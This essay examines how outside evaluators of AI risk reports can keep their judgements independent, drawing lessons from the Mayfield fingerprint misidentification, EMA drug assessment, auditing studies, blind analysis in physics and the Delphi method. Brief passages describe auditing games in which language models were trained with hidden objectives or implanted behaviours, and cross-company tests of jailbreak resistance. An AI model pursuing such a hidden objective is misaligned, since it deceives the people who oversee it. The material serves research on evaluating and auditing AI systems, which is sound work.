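On 11 March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from the evidence. On 19 March the FBI's laboratory attributed it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was free the next day. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, set out these events in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

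Four experts had made the same mistake. FBI examiner Terry Green found Mayfield's print among the candidates from a computer search. John Massey, a retired examiner working under contract, verified the match, and Wieners, the head of the unit, reviewed the result. Both knew what Green had concluded. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected, later agreed with the FBI.

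The FBI asked seven outside specialists what had gone wrong. They considered the two later FBI examinations "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion and recommended blind verification. The Inspector General was more cautious in *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the same review. Massey, the formal verifier, had left no notes and declined to be interviewed, so there was little evidence of what had influenced him. Colleagues described him as careful, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. Wieners, the other later examiner, admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review, but his review was not the formal verification.

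The Inspector General also gave weight to Moses's mistake, because Moses was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues. This is a reasonable argument that career pressure didn't cause the error, but it doesn't rule out anchoring on the FBI's conclusion. Moses later described how his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he knew that conclusion even though he was institutionally independent. Each of the four examiners had either found the match or knew about it when comparing the prints, so the case can't show whether a blind verifier would have caught the error.

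A blind verifier might well have made the same mistake, because the prints of Mayfield and Daoud were unusually alike, with as many as ten small features in similar positions. But five of the 15 points of similarity that Green charted matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were unclear marks in the Madrid print that Green took for real features after seeing Mayfield's print. None of the five was among the seven features Green had recorded before the computer search.

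A verifier who didn't know Green's conclusion would still have been exposed to this second kind of influence, because verifiers have to look at the suspect's print. The Inspector General therefore recommended both blind verification and having examiners record the features of a crime-scene print in writing before comparing it with any other print. Forensic scientists have since developed the second idea into a practice called *sequential unmasking*. The laboratory was already making major changes to its verification procedures when the review came out.

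FBI examiners told the Inspector General that a second examiner very rarely declined to verify a match. Wieners had not had to settle any such dispute since 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The record of agreement can't show whether the first examiners were very careful or the check was catching almost nothing. The laboratory's rule for disagreements may also have discouraged dissent, because any difference went to a supervisor, whose decision could imply that one of the examiners had made a mistake.

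The Spanish police disagreed, and on 13 April they sent the FBI a report with the result "negativo". Two days later, without finding out why, the FBI laboratory told the counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Green had prepared charts of the match for the Spanish police in March, so they probably knew the FBI's conclusion and rejected it anyway. A reviewer who knows the first conclusion can therefore still catch an error, but the FBI had no rule that required it to act on the objection. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have found out why the Spanish police disagreed and given the prints to an examiner who had not taken a position.

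### Europe's two drug assessors

When a company applies to the European Medicines Agency to sell a new medicine across the European Union, two experts from the agency's assessing committee, the *rapporteur* and the *co-rapporteur*, lead the scientific assessment. Under the older arrangement, each assessed the company's file and wrote a separate report, which is close to blind parallel review.

The agency changed this for most applications that started from May 2021. *Additional measures to allow experts to focus on COVID-19 activities*, by agency staff members Palmi and Castelnovo, describes the new timetable. The rapporteur's report is due on day 80. The co-rapporteur adds a critique of it and any new questions by day 95, and the committee sends the company its list of questions on day 120. This change made the co-rapporteur a reviewer of the rapporteur's work in the first phase.

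The agency made the change to free experts for the growing number of COVID-19 applications. It did not claim separate reports had been useless, and it called the measure temporary, though the slides give no end date. It made exceptions for COVID-19 products, gene and cell therapies, very complex applications and re-examinations of earlier decisions. The agency seems to have thought a full second assessment was still worth doing when a case was difficult or a mistake would be especially serious.

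Palmi and Castelnovo argue that the assessment remains robust because the whole committee comments on both positions and the later phases are unchanged. That may be right, but they give no figures on how often the two separate reports used to disagree or the co-rapporteur found a problem the rapporteur had missed. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much protection the agency gave up.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports resemble the critique more than the separate report. A drug regulator with legal powers and a permanent network of experts found two full assessments too much work during a busy period, so AI evaluators with small staffs will probably face the same pressure at every major release. They could do as the agency did and save blind reviews for the most important cases.

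### The nearest examples in AI

No published AI evaluation has followed the whole procedure on a new model, but two exercises in 2025 used parts of it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

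The researchers could score each team's conclusion because this exercise had a known right answer, which real safety reviews lack. The exercise shows that investigators can find a serious problem without a briefing on what to look for. But every team was blind, so it can't show whether a briefing would have helped or misled them. The teams also had reason to expect that something was wrong with the model, whereas an evaluator who has just read a reassuring risk report may expect to find nothing.

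Researchers can now repeat such games more easily. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open-source copy of the model (December 2025) and AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours (March 2026). An experimenter could give some teams a false assurance about one of these models and see whether they found its hidden behaviour less often than the other teams.

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models so that the other's tests would work. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the companies published their findings at the same time and that no model appeared seriously misaligned. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1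 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was blind to the other's view of its own models. The models were already public, so each team could read the developer's published safety results before it began testing. OpenAI's report, published on 27 August, also discusses Anthropic's new findings, so OpenAI had seen them before publication. In the report, OpenAI notes that Anthropic found o3 robust in its tests and that OpenAI had found similar results internally.

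Anthropic calls the assessments "simultaneous". Publishing at the same time stops either company from adjusting its report after the public reaction to the other's. But neither the shared publication date nor the word "simultaneous" establishes that each company finalized its findings before receiving the other's, as sealed conclusions would require.

The exercise did more to keep the companies' methods separate. Some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual research, including whistleblowing and what Anthropic called bizarre behaviour, and OpenAI considered these tests valuable. An evaluator with its own list of dangers can find ones the developer didn't list, even after reading the developer's conclusions.

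Bringing one's own tests also has a drawback. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which people had got particular models to break their instructions. OpenAI had developed these attacks against its own models, and it was not surprised that the Claude models resisted them well. Another test measured resistance to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. In one scenario of that test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its AI grader. OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

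### What blinding cannot remove

Blind judges can still make the same mistake. In the biopsy study, a single pathologist was wrong 34.7% of the time. If every biopsy had been equally difficult and the pathologists' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong in about 4.2% of cases, and they would have agreed on the same wrong diagnosis in fewer. Blind pathologists actually agreed on a wrong diagnosis in about 5.9% of cases.

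Some biopsies are difficult for everyone, which probably explains much of the difference. Shared training may also explain some of it. Pathologists learn from similar textbooks and teachers, so if the whole profession underrates a warning sign, all three will make the same mistake. The study might not count it as a mistake, because it measured accuracy against the consensus of three other pathologists. Blinding does not remove shared errors of this kind, among pathologists or AI evaluators.

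Earlier involvement with a case is another shared influence. A drug company can ask the European Medicines Agency for scientific advice while developing a medicine. About a fifth of the members of the group that prepares this advice also sit on the committee that later assesses the application, according to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU bodies. An expert who helped a company plan its trials may be slow to notice a flaw in the plan, even without seeing a colleague's opinion. An AI evaluator who has advised a developer on its tests and later judges the results is in the same position.

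Blind judges also depend on whoever selects the material. The three pathologists all examined the same slide, or a neighbouring slice of the same tissue, and knew little about the patient beyond age, sex and the site of the biopsy. If the slices did not include the most dangerous part of the growth, all three could be wrong. The rapporteur and the co-rapporteur both read the file that the drug company submitted. Two AI evaluators working separately would both miss a dangerous behaviour if it appeared only in a version of the model that the developer had not given them. To find it, at least one would need the right to ask for other versions.

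## Recording a judgement before seeing the developer's

Blind parallel review doesn't suit assessments of a developer's written argument, and it is wasteful when the developer knows things that would improve the outsider's tests. *Staged disclosure* is a compromise that needs only one judge, who records a conclusion, then receives more information and records any change to that conclusion.

The judge starts with the raw evidence, such as transcripts of a model's behaviour, and writes down a conclusion and a level of confidence. Someone else then hands over the next item. The judge revises or keeps the conclusion, gives a reason, and only then receives another item. Nobody may edit earlier entries. To prove later that the entries are unchanged, the judge can leave a dated copy with a third party or publish a *cryptographic hash* of the file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents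 but stops matching if anyone alters them.

Suppose an outside team gives a model 50 hacking tasks. Its log might look like this.

| What the team has just received | Estimated success rate | 90% range | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of its own tests | 36% | 25% to 47% | (first estimate) |
| The developer's technical advice | 42% | 31% to 53% | The model had been losing its notes, so the team reran the long tasks |
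| The developer's report, which gives 20% | 38% | 27% to 49% | Two successes relied on a loophole described in the report |

The team's final estimate of 38% is not independent of the developer's 20%, and if the team published only the final figure, readers would have to guess how much weight it had given to the developer's. The log also records the team's estimate from before it saw the developer's figure. That estimate, 42%, is much closer to independent, and a reader who doubts the point about the loophole can go back to it. The log also shows that after reading the developer's low figure, the team threw out two successes but did not recheck any failures, which may be a sign of anchoring.

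### Fingerprint examiners

Forensic scientists became interested in the order of evidence because examiners sometimes read the same print differently when they were told something different about it. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but did not know when. The researchers searched old case files and found, for each expert, a pair of prints that that expert had declared a match in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

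A colleague then gave each expert their own old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. The experts had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One of the five again called the pair a match. Three called it a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide.

The study had no control group of experts who re-examined old prints without a misleading story, so some of the changed decisions may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice sometimes reached different conclusions. But inconsistency is unlikely to explain the whole result. Even if examiners changed three in ten of their decisions for no particular reason, there would be only about a 3% chance of at least four out of five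 doing so.

The story also gave the experts an unusually strong reason to expect a non-match, because it presented the pair of prints as a famous mistake. Few system cards would give an evaluator such a strong reason to expect a model to be safe. But comparing fingerprints is a fairly well-defined task. Dror and colleagues report that in earlier experiments an emotional story influenced students only when the prints were unclear, and much of the evidence in a safety review is unclear.

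The test demonstrates the problem but does not test a remedy. Forensic scientists have proposed one called *linear sequential unmasking*. In a fingerprint case, the examiner studies the crime-scene print and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes two further rules, which limit the changes an examiner may make to the first analysis and require a record of each one. A laboratory might, for example, allow changes only to features that the examiner had marked as uncertain. These rules are meant to prevent the error in the Mayfield case, where an examiner saw features in an unclear print after looking at the suspect's print.

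Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021 for expert decisions in general, not just comparisons between two samples. It ranks each piece of information by three criteria, which *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists as biasing power, objectivity and relevance. The judge starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A forensic pathologist would examine the body before reading anything else about the case, and a detective would watch camera footage before reading what witnesses said.

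These criteria can conflict. A developer's internal review of its own model may be both the most relevant document an evaluator receives and the most biasing. Someone then has to decide the order in which the evaluator sees the documents, ideally a person who won't be writing the verdict.

A common objection is that context is often part of the evidence. A pathologist who does not know that the dead man worked with a rare poison may never test for it. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) accepts that experts need relevant information but argues that it can also bias them, so the procedure delays it instead of withholding it. The pathologist would examine the body and record the findings before learning about the man's job and ordering the test. Examiners should never receive information that has no bearing on the task, such as a suspect's confession in a fingerprint comparison.

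This is a good reply as long as the person judging can go back and run more tests. A pathologist who learns about a poison after the family has cremated the body can no longer test for it. An outside evaluator has the same problem if access to the model ends on the day the developer's report arrives, so any timetable for staged disclosure has to leave time for new tests after the last document arrives.

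### Auditors and the client's figure

Financial auditors already record something like a first judgement. They can check a figure in a company's accounts by predicting it from other information and comparing the two. For instance, an auditor might multiply the number of employees by their typical pay and compare the result with the reported wage bill. In the United States, the rules for this are in *AS 2305*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies.

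Under the standard, the auditor develops an expectation from sources such as earlier accounts, budgets and industry data. While planning the test, the auditor considers how large a difference from the company's figure to accept without further investigation. If the difference is larger, the auditor can ask management to explain it, but should ordinarily look for other evidence that the explanation is true. When the comparison is the main test of an important figure, the auditor must document the expectation and the factors behind it.

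The standard does not forbid the auditor from looking at the company's figure before forming the expectation. A June 2024 proposal, described in PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, would have closed part of this gap by barring auditors from using the company's own figure, or information based on it, to develop the expectation, a practice known as *circular auditing*. But in May 2026 the board's new leaders dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects they had inherited, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The proposed revision of AS 2305 is not on the November 2026 agenda in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

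The international standard, ISA 520, also requires the auditor to form an expectation. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), proposed a revision in August 2026. The summary in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, covers how precise the expectation must be and how large a difference from the client's figure the auditor may accept, but it contains no requirement to form the expectation before seeing that figure.

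Recording a judgement before seeing someone else's can make a large difference. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, gave a case based on a real audit to 59 auditors from a large firm, who had about four years' experience on average. The client reported a gross profit of $20.0 million, which was $1 million too high because management had not updated its standard costs. The auditors received three years of earlier accounts and had to predict the current gross profit. While predicting, 31 randomly chosen auditors could see the client's current accounts and the other 28 could not.

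The auditors who could not see the accounts predicted $18.1 million on average, and those who could predicted $19.7 million. The second group's average was about 85% of the way from the first group's average to the client's figure.

Both groups then saw the same material, including the client's accounts, five possible reasons for the rise in profit (two innocent and three involving errors) and the result of an audit check on each reason. Of the auditors who had made their predictions blind, 54% picked the correct reason, compared with 13% of the informed group. About 65% of the informed group chose an innocent one. Only two of the six informed auditors who ranked the most useful check first went on to identify the error, compared with 14 of 16 in the blind group.

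This is the most direct evidence that it helps to form a judgement first, because by the end everyone had the same information and only the order differed. It is still one experiment with a single case, in which the client's figure was wrong. Pike and colleagues did not test correct accounts, so we don't know how many false alarms the blind auditors would have raised. The auditors also had no history with the client, and no senior colleague reviewed their work. Pike and colleagues doubt that audit firms could simply require every auditor to form expectations before seeing any of the current year's accounts.

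AI evaluators may find it easier than auditors to record a judgement first, because they can finish at least their first tests before opening the developer's results. But an evaluator's first estimate may take weeks of testing, while an auditor can make a prediction from old accounts in perhaps an hour.

### Checking an estimate or making one

Some figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as the future cost of warranty repairs. Holmstrom (2021), in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, lists three ways US standards let an auditor test them. The auditor can examine management's method and assumptions, look at later events that bear on the estimate, or develop an independent estimate. The US standard on estimates is AS 2501, and its international counterpart, ISA 540, offers a similar choice.

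Auditors mostly choose to examine management's work. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they handled difficult estimates, such as the value of an asset with no market price. The auditors overwhelmingly described checking management's estimate one element at a time. They reported failing to notice when an estimate conflicted with the company's other data or with conditions outside the company. They also relied too much on specialists to find and challenge the most important assumptions.

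Suppose a company values a factory by assuming that the factory's sales will grow by 5% a year. An auditor checks the arithmetic, the interest rate and the growth assumption, finds each one defensible, and accepts the valuation. But the company's budget, which is in a different file, shows that it plans to close one of the factory's two production lines. An auditor who had set out to value the factory independently would probably have asked for the budget.

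The interviews can't show how often such failures lead to wrong accounts, but they suggest that laziness isn't the only cause of the failures. Griffith and colleagues blame the division of knowledge between auditors and specialists, and standards and company policies that emphasise checking management's model. Inspections by regulators reinforce these habits. Holmstrom notes that auditors also often lack the data or knowledge to make their own estimate.

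Reviews of AI risk reports could go wrong in the same way. A reviewer might accept on one page that a model can't work reliably without supervision, and on another that the developer's engineers leave it running overnight, because there is evidence for each statement. Making an independent estimate of the risk before reading the report, even a rough one, would give the reviewer a reason to consider such facts together. METR partly does this by taking its own measurements of Anthropic's models, but it measures what the models can do, not the risk.

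### Hidden offsets in physics

Physicists face a similar temptation when they measure something that others have already measured. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared historical measurements with later, better values and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In one of their examples, a leading 1941 review put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 299,792, so the review was wrong by four times its stated error. Several measurements from the preceding years had agreed with each other and were too low.

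One possible reason is that several teams used similar equipment and so made similar errors. Another is that a team whose result is far from the accepted value rechecks the experiment and finds something to correct, while a team whose result is close stops looking and publishes. Even if every correction is valid, the results drift towards the accepted value. The historical record isn't enough to separate these causes, and overconfidence would also explain error ranges that are too narrow.

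*Blind analysis* removes the second cause by hiding the answer from the people working it out. One version adds a secret number, or *offset*, to the data. Without an offset, a team in 1941 might see that its uncorrected measurement of the speed of light is 299,790, which is 14 above the accepted value. It would then look for reasons why its result might be too high. It might find a real error in a measured distance, which lowers the result by 5, and stop there because it is satisfied that it is getting closer.

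With blind analysis, a computer picks a random number between −100 and 100, say 63, and adds it to the result without telling the team. The team sees 299,853. It finds the distance error, which lowers the figure to 299,848, but it can't tell whether the correction moved the real result towards the accepted value or away from it. It therefore has no reason to stop checking, and it finds a timing error that raises the figure by 3, to 299,851. The team declares the analysis finished and agrees to publish whatever comes out. The computer then subtracts 63, and the result is 299,788.

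The team could guess that the offset was about 77 by assuming the accepted value was right, but that is what it is supposed to be testing. The range of possible offsets has to be wide compared with the disagreements that matter, because an offset between −2 and 2 would have hidden almost nothing.

Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment measures how muons (heavier relatives of the electron) behave in a magnetic field. Two physicists outside the team set the experiment's main clock to a slightly wrong frequency and kept the true setting secret in sealed envelopes. The team opened the envelopes in 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was complete, and its result matched an earlier one from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The match is more informative because the team could not have steered its analysis towards the earlier number.

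An AI evaluator could hide a total score in a similar way while deciding which test runs to disqualify. These decisions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. With a hidden offset, evaluators who knew the developer's score would not know whether disqualifying a run moved their own score closer to it. The technique can't be applied to a written judgement, such as that a risk is "very low", because it needs a numerical result. It also doesn't correct faults in the test itself.

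### Whether the first judgement holds

Evaluators could also become anchored to their own recorded conclusions. An evaluator who has recorded an estimate of 45% may defend it against good evidence that the true figure is 20%, especially if changing it feels like admitting a mistake. Linear sequential unmasking adds to this risk when it restricts later changes to the recorded conclusion.

The evidence that people anchor on their own first judgements is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman's students seem to have stayed too close to their own partial answers, but the peer reviewers in Liu and colleagues' trial did not anchor on their first scores. Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019) suggest in *Improving Auditors’ Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management’s Estimate Assumptions* that auditors' preliminary conclusions affect how they interpret later evidence. In their account, auditors start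 out wanting to support management, so their preliminary conclusions favour management, and they then dismiss contrary evidence. An early conclusion can therefore preserve a bias the judge already had, and writing the conclusion down would not remove that bias.

In another experiment, by contrast, the first judgement had too little effect. Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020), in *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence?*, varied whether auditors made their own estimate before or after management tried to persuade them. Making the estimate afterwards reduced management's influence, but auditors who made it beforehand remained susceptible. A version of the study under a later title, *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence*, attributes this to *recency*, the tendency to give more weight to whatever came last.

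This seems to contradict the gross profit experiment, where auditors did better if they made their prediction first, but the tasks were different. Pike and colleagues showed the auditors a figure and then had them investigate it, so they considered the evidence last. In the later study, the auditors who made their estimate first then heard what management preferred. If auditors were swayed most by what they considered last, a sealed estimate protects an evaluator much less when they read the developer's argument just before writing the verdict.

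An evaluator could guard against both problems by making one estimate before reading the developer's report and another after. For the second, the evaluator would return to the transcripts, work out a new estimate from them, and compare it with the first. The second estimate would not be blind, but the evaluator would consider their own evidence last. Neither experiment tested this combination.

Letting evaluators choose their own methods may also help. Holmstrom gave senior auditors an independent estimate that was well above management's and measured how far they relied on it. Some had chosen an important input to the estimate themselves, while others were given an input their team had already chosen. Holmstrom found no effect across the whole group. But among auditors with relevant experience who used a method they could not see inside, those who had chosen the input relied on the estimate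 more. This result is tentative because it appeared only after Holmstrom separated the experienced auditors from the rest. Letting evaluators choose also has a drawback, because those who feel that an estimate is their own may be harder to talk out of a bad one.

The log can reduce the pressure to keep an estimate or to change it if evaluators must record a reason for either choice. An evaluator who stays at 45% after reading that the developer got 20% would have to explain the gap, perhaps by rerunning ten of the disputed tasks with the developer's settings. One who moves to 25% would have to name the runs that justify the move. "The developer has more experience with the model" might be a sound reason to move, but readers of the log would see that the change rested on trust rather than new evidence.

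## The Delphi method and its private first round

Staged disclosure protects one evaluator's first judgement, but it doesn't help several evaluators learn from each other. The *Delphi method* is meant to do both. In the *private first round*, several experts answer the same question, each before seeing any other answer. They then see an anonymous summary of all the answers and answer again. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

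### The procedure

A coordinator chooses the experts, writes the question and passes on all messages. The steps vary, but a typical study goes like this.

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. In RAND's experiments the participants sat in separate cubicles, as INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows. This stops the most senior or talkative person from setting the direction.
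2. The coordinator sends everyone a summary without names. It usually gives the median and the two *quartiles*, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and sometimes the reasons. A written summary also leaves out the talk in meetings that has more to do with people's interests than with the problem.
3. Each expert privately keeps or changes their answer. Nobody else knows who changed, so it costs little to admit a mistake.
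4. The coordinator repeats the summary and the revision. This gives experts a chance to respond to each other's reasons, or to discover that they had read the question differently.
5. The study stops according to a rule, such as after three rounds or when the median stops moving. If the rule were to stop when everyone agrees, experts would have a reason to give in.
6. The coordinator pools the final answers, usually by taking the median. Every expert's answer counts and nobody has to sign a consensus, so there is less pressure to conform.

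*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives most of these reasons for the design. Some versions still put pressure on dissenters. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes one in which the coordinator asks experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of responses to defend or reconsider them. The coordinator doesn't ask this of experts near the median, even if they were guessing.

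The coordinator can also bias the result. *The Delphi Method*, a later book of the same title by Linstone and Turoff, lists common reasons why Delphi studies fail. These include coordinators who impose their own view of the problem through a rigid questionnaire, or who ignore disagreements until the dissenters drop out, which leaves an artificial consensus. If an AI developer wrote the questionnaire for a panel on its own model, the panelists would start from the developer's framing of the threats.

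### Agreement about atomic bombs

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early study that RAND had kept secret for about a decade. The experts had to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose the best American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount.

According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the last round the range had narrowed to 167 to 360, and the highest answer was about twice the lowest instead of 100 times.

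Nobody has tested the range of 167 to 360, so nobody knows whether it was a good answer. The narrowing doesn't show that it was, because if every expert moves halfway to the median, the spread halves and the median stays the same.

People's estimates can converge even when there is nothing to measure. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a hostile review that RAND itself published, compares Delphi with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. People who watched it alone gave different estimates of how far it had moved. When they then watched in groups of two or three and heard each other's estimates, they soon converged on a shared figure.

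The comparison is a little unfair, because Delphi experts usually know something about the question. But Sackman is right that only the first round contains independent answers. In later rounds, experts know the coordinator will probably report the median as the group's best estimate, and they may treat it as correct. Some may also move towards it just to avoid another tedious round.

Dalkey's data suggest that agreement is a better sign of accuracy in the first round than in later ones. Dalkey gave students questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In the first round, the group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of its answers. After the students saw the medians and quartiles, their answers were closer together, but the errors were larger than the same spread would have implied in the first round. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged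 too much. A panel of AI evaluators should therefore publish its first-round answers as well as its final ones.

### Whether seeing other answers helps

The revisions may improve the group's answer, although convergence does not prove that the answer is accurate. In Dalkey's experiments, the group's median after the first feedback became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80. Dalkey described the improvement as small.

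RAND also compared Delphi with ordinary discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered ten questions by questionnaire and ten in a meeting. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions and the meeting's answer on seven, a difference that could easily be chance. In a study by Robert Campbell, which Dalkey cites, Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators better than groups that could talk freely, and two worse. Sackman objects that Campbell's discussion groups had no leader and had to follow a rigid timetable, and that the 16 indicators partly moved together. A normal committee with a chair might have done better.

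Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), reviewed the experiments published by then.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers pooled without any contact | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is more surprising, because pooling separate answers keeps the experts' errors as independent as possible, yet Delphi usually did better. The experts seem to have gained more from the feedback than they lost in independence, but counting studies does not show how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original, and they found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

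In a later experiment, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about geography and crime five times in a row. Between estimates, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everybody's answers. Those who saw other people's answers gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's estimate did not become reliably more accurate.

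Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that seeing other people's estimates can make a group more accurate. They put people in networks where each person saw only the average estimate of their contacts. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's estimate improved over the rounds. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group drifted towards that person's first estimate, which helped only if that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth.

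The shape of the network can't explain the whole difference between the two experiments. The Zurich groups were evenly connected too, since everyone saw the same information about the others in their group. A better explanation may be who changes their mind. Suppose the true value is 40 and three people answer 30, 40 and 80, for an average of 50. If all three move halfway to the average, they answer 40, 45 and 65, and the average is still 50. If only the person who said 80 moves, the answers are 30, 40 and 65, and the average falls to 45. Feedback improves the average when the people with the worst estimates move the most.

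Becker and colleagues found this pattern, as Dalkey had almost 50 years earlier. The students who kept their first answers had tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Where that tendency is weak, feedback will bring the answers closer together without making them much more accurate. That may have happened in Zurich, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

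In an AI evaluation, the developer is like the person connected to everyone. The outside teams may have little contact with each other, but they have probably all read the developer's system card. If they then move towards the developer's estimate, the result will improve only if that estimate is closer to the truth than theirs.

### Discussion after a private estimate

Delphi's written summaries are a poor way to sort out a misunderstanding. The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant that lets the experts talk. Each expert first investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then see the anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out evidence and different readings of the question without pushing for agreement. Each expert then privately makes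 a second estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

For example, five evaluators might estimate the chance that a model could run a cyberattack "without help". Discussion might reveal that two of them had assumed a person would fix broken software along the way and three had not. The evaluators might never have discovered this difference if they had only seen the group's median estimate after each of several rounds.

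Early evidence gives little support for adding discussion. In one of Dalkey's experiments, 23 people answered privately, saw the medians and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before making final private estimates. The feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four, while the discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. When Campbell's Delphi groups met to discuss some of their forecasts, seven of the nine got worse.

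These results may not apply well to experts who hold different evidence. Dalkey's participants were students with general knowledge and no documents, so they had few facts to share. In a later experiment, reported in *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) added a relevant fact to the medians and quartiles, and accuracy rose significantly. Telling each person where their answer ranked in the group worked no better than giving the medians and quartiles. Showing students each other's reasons had not helped in Dalkey's earlier work either. Discussion is therefore most likely to help when someone knows a fact that the others don't, such as that the testing software crashed.

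Some evidence also supports the IDEA protocol's request for a range. In one of Dalkey's experiments, 30 people gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. After feedback, the median improved in ten cases and worsened in one. This was the largest improvement in the series of experiments, but there was no control group.

### Panels on AI risk

In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI used a Delphi study to help build quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its experts looked at AI systems' scores on sets of hacking tasks, then estimated how a system with such scores would affect parts of an attack, such as its chance of success. If a score was too low because testers had failed to bring out the system's full ability, every expert who relied on it would tend to underestimate the danger, even if they answered privately.

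The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a different kind of panel, which grades companies on their safety practices. In the summer edition, seven experts assessed nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They gave letter grades with optional written justifications, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

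The panel has a private first round and no second, so it resembles the groups in Rowe and Wright's review for which researchers simply pooled separate answers. This design avoids the false agreement that feedback can produce. But an expert who misread a document can't learn of the mistake from the others, and readers of the index can't see how far the experts disagreed.

On 3 June 2026 the panel received grading sheets prepared by the institute's staff, along with survey answers from five of the nine companies. The sheets drew mainly on the companies' own publications, such as system cards, research papers and safety policies, but also included news reports, benchmark results and independent research. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

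The panel evidently did not adopt the companies' opinions of themselves. The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Experts can read a company's own account without accepting its conclusion, especially when they are grading its practices against a standard. Still, the experts were given the same sheets, so if a company falsely reported that it had run a test, everyone who graded that area would probably give it too much credit, and averaging their grades would not correct this.

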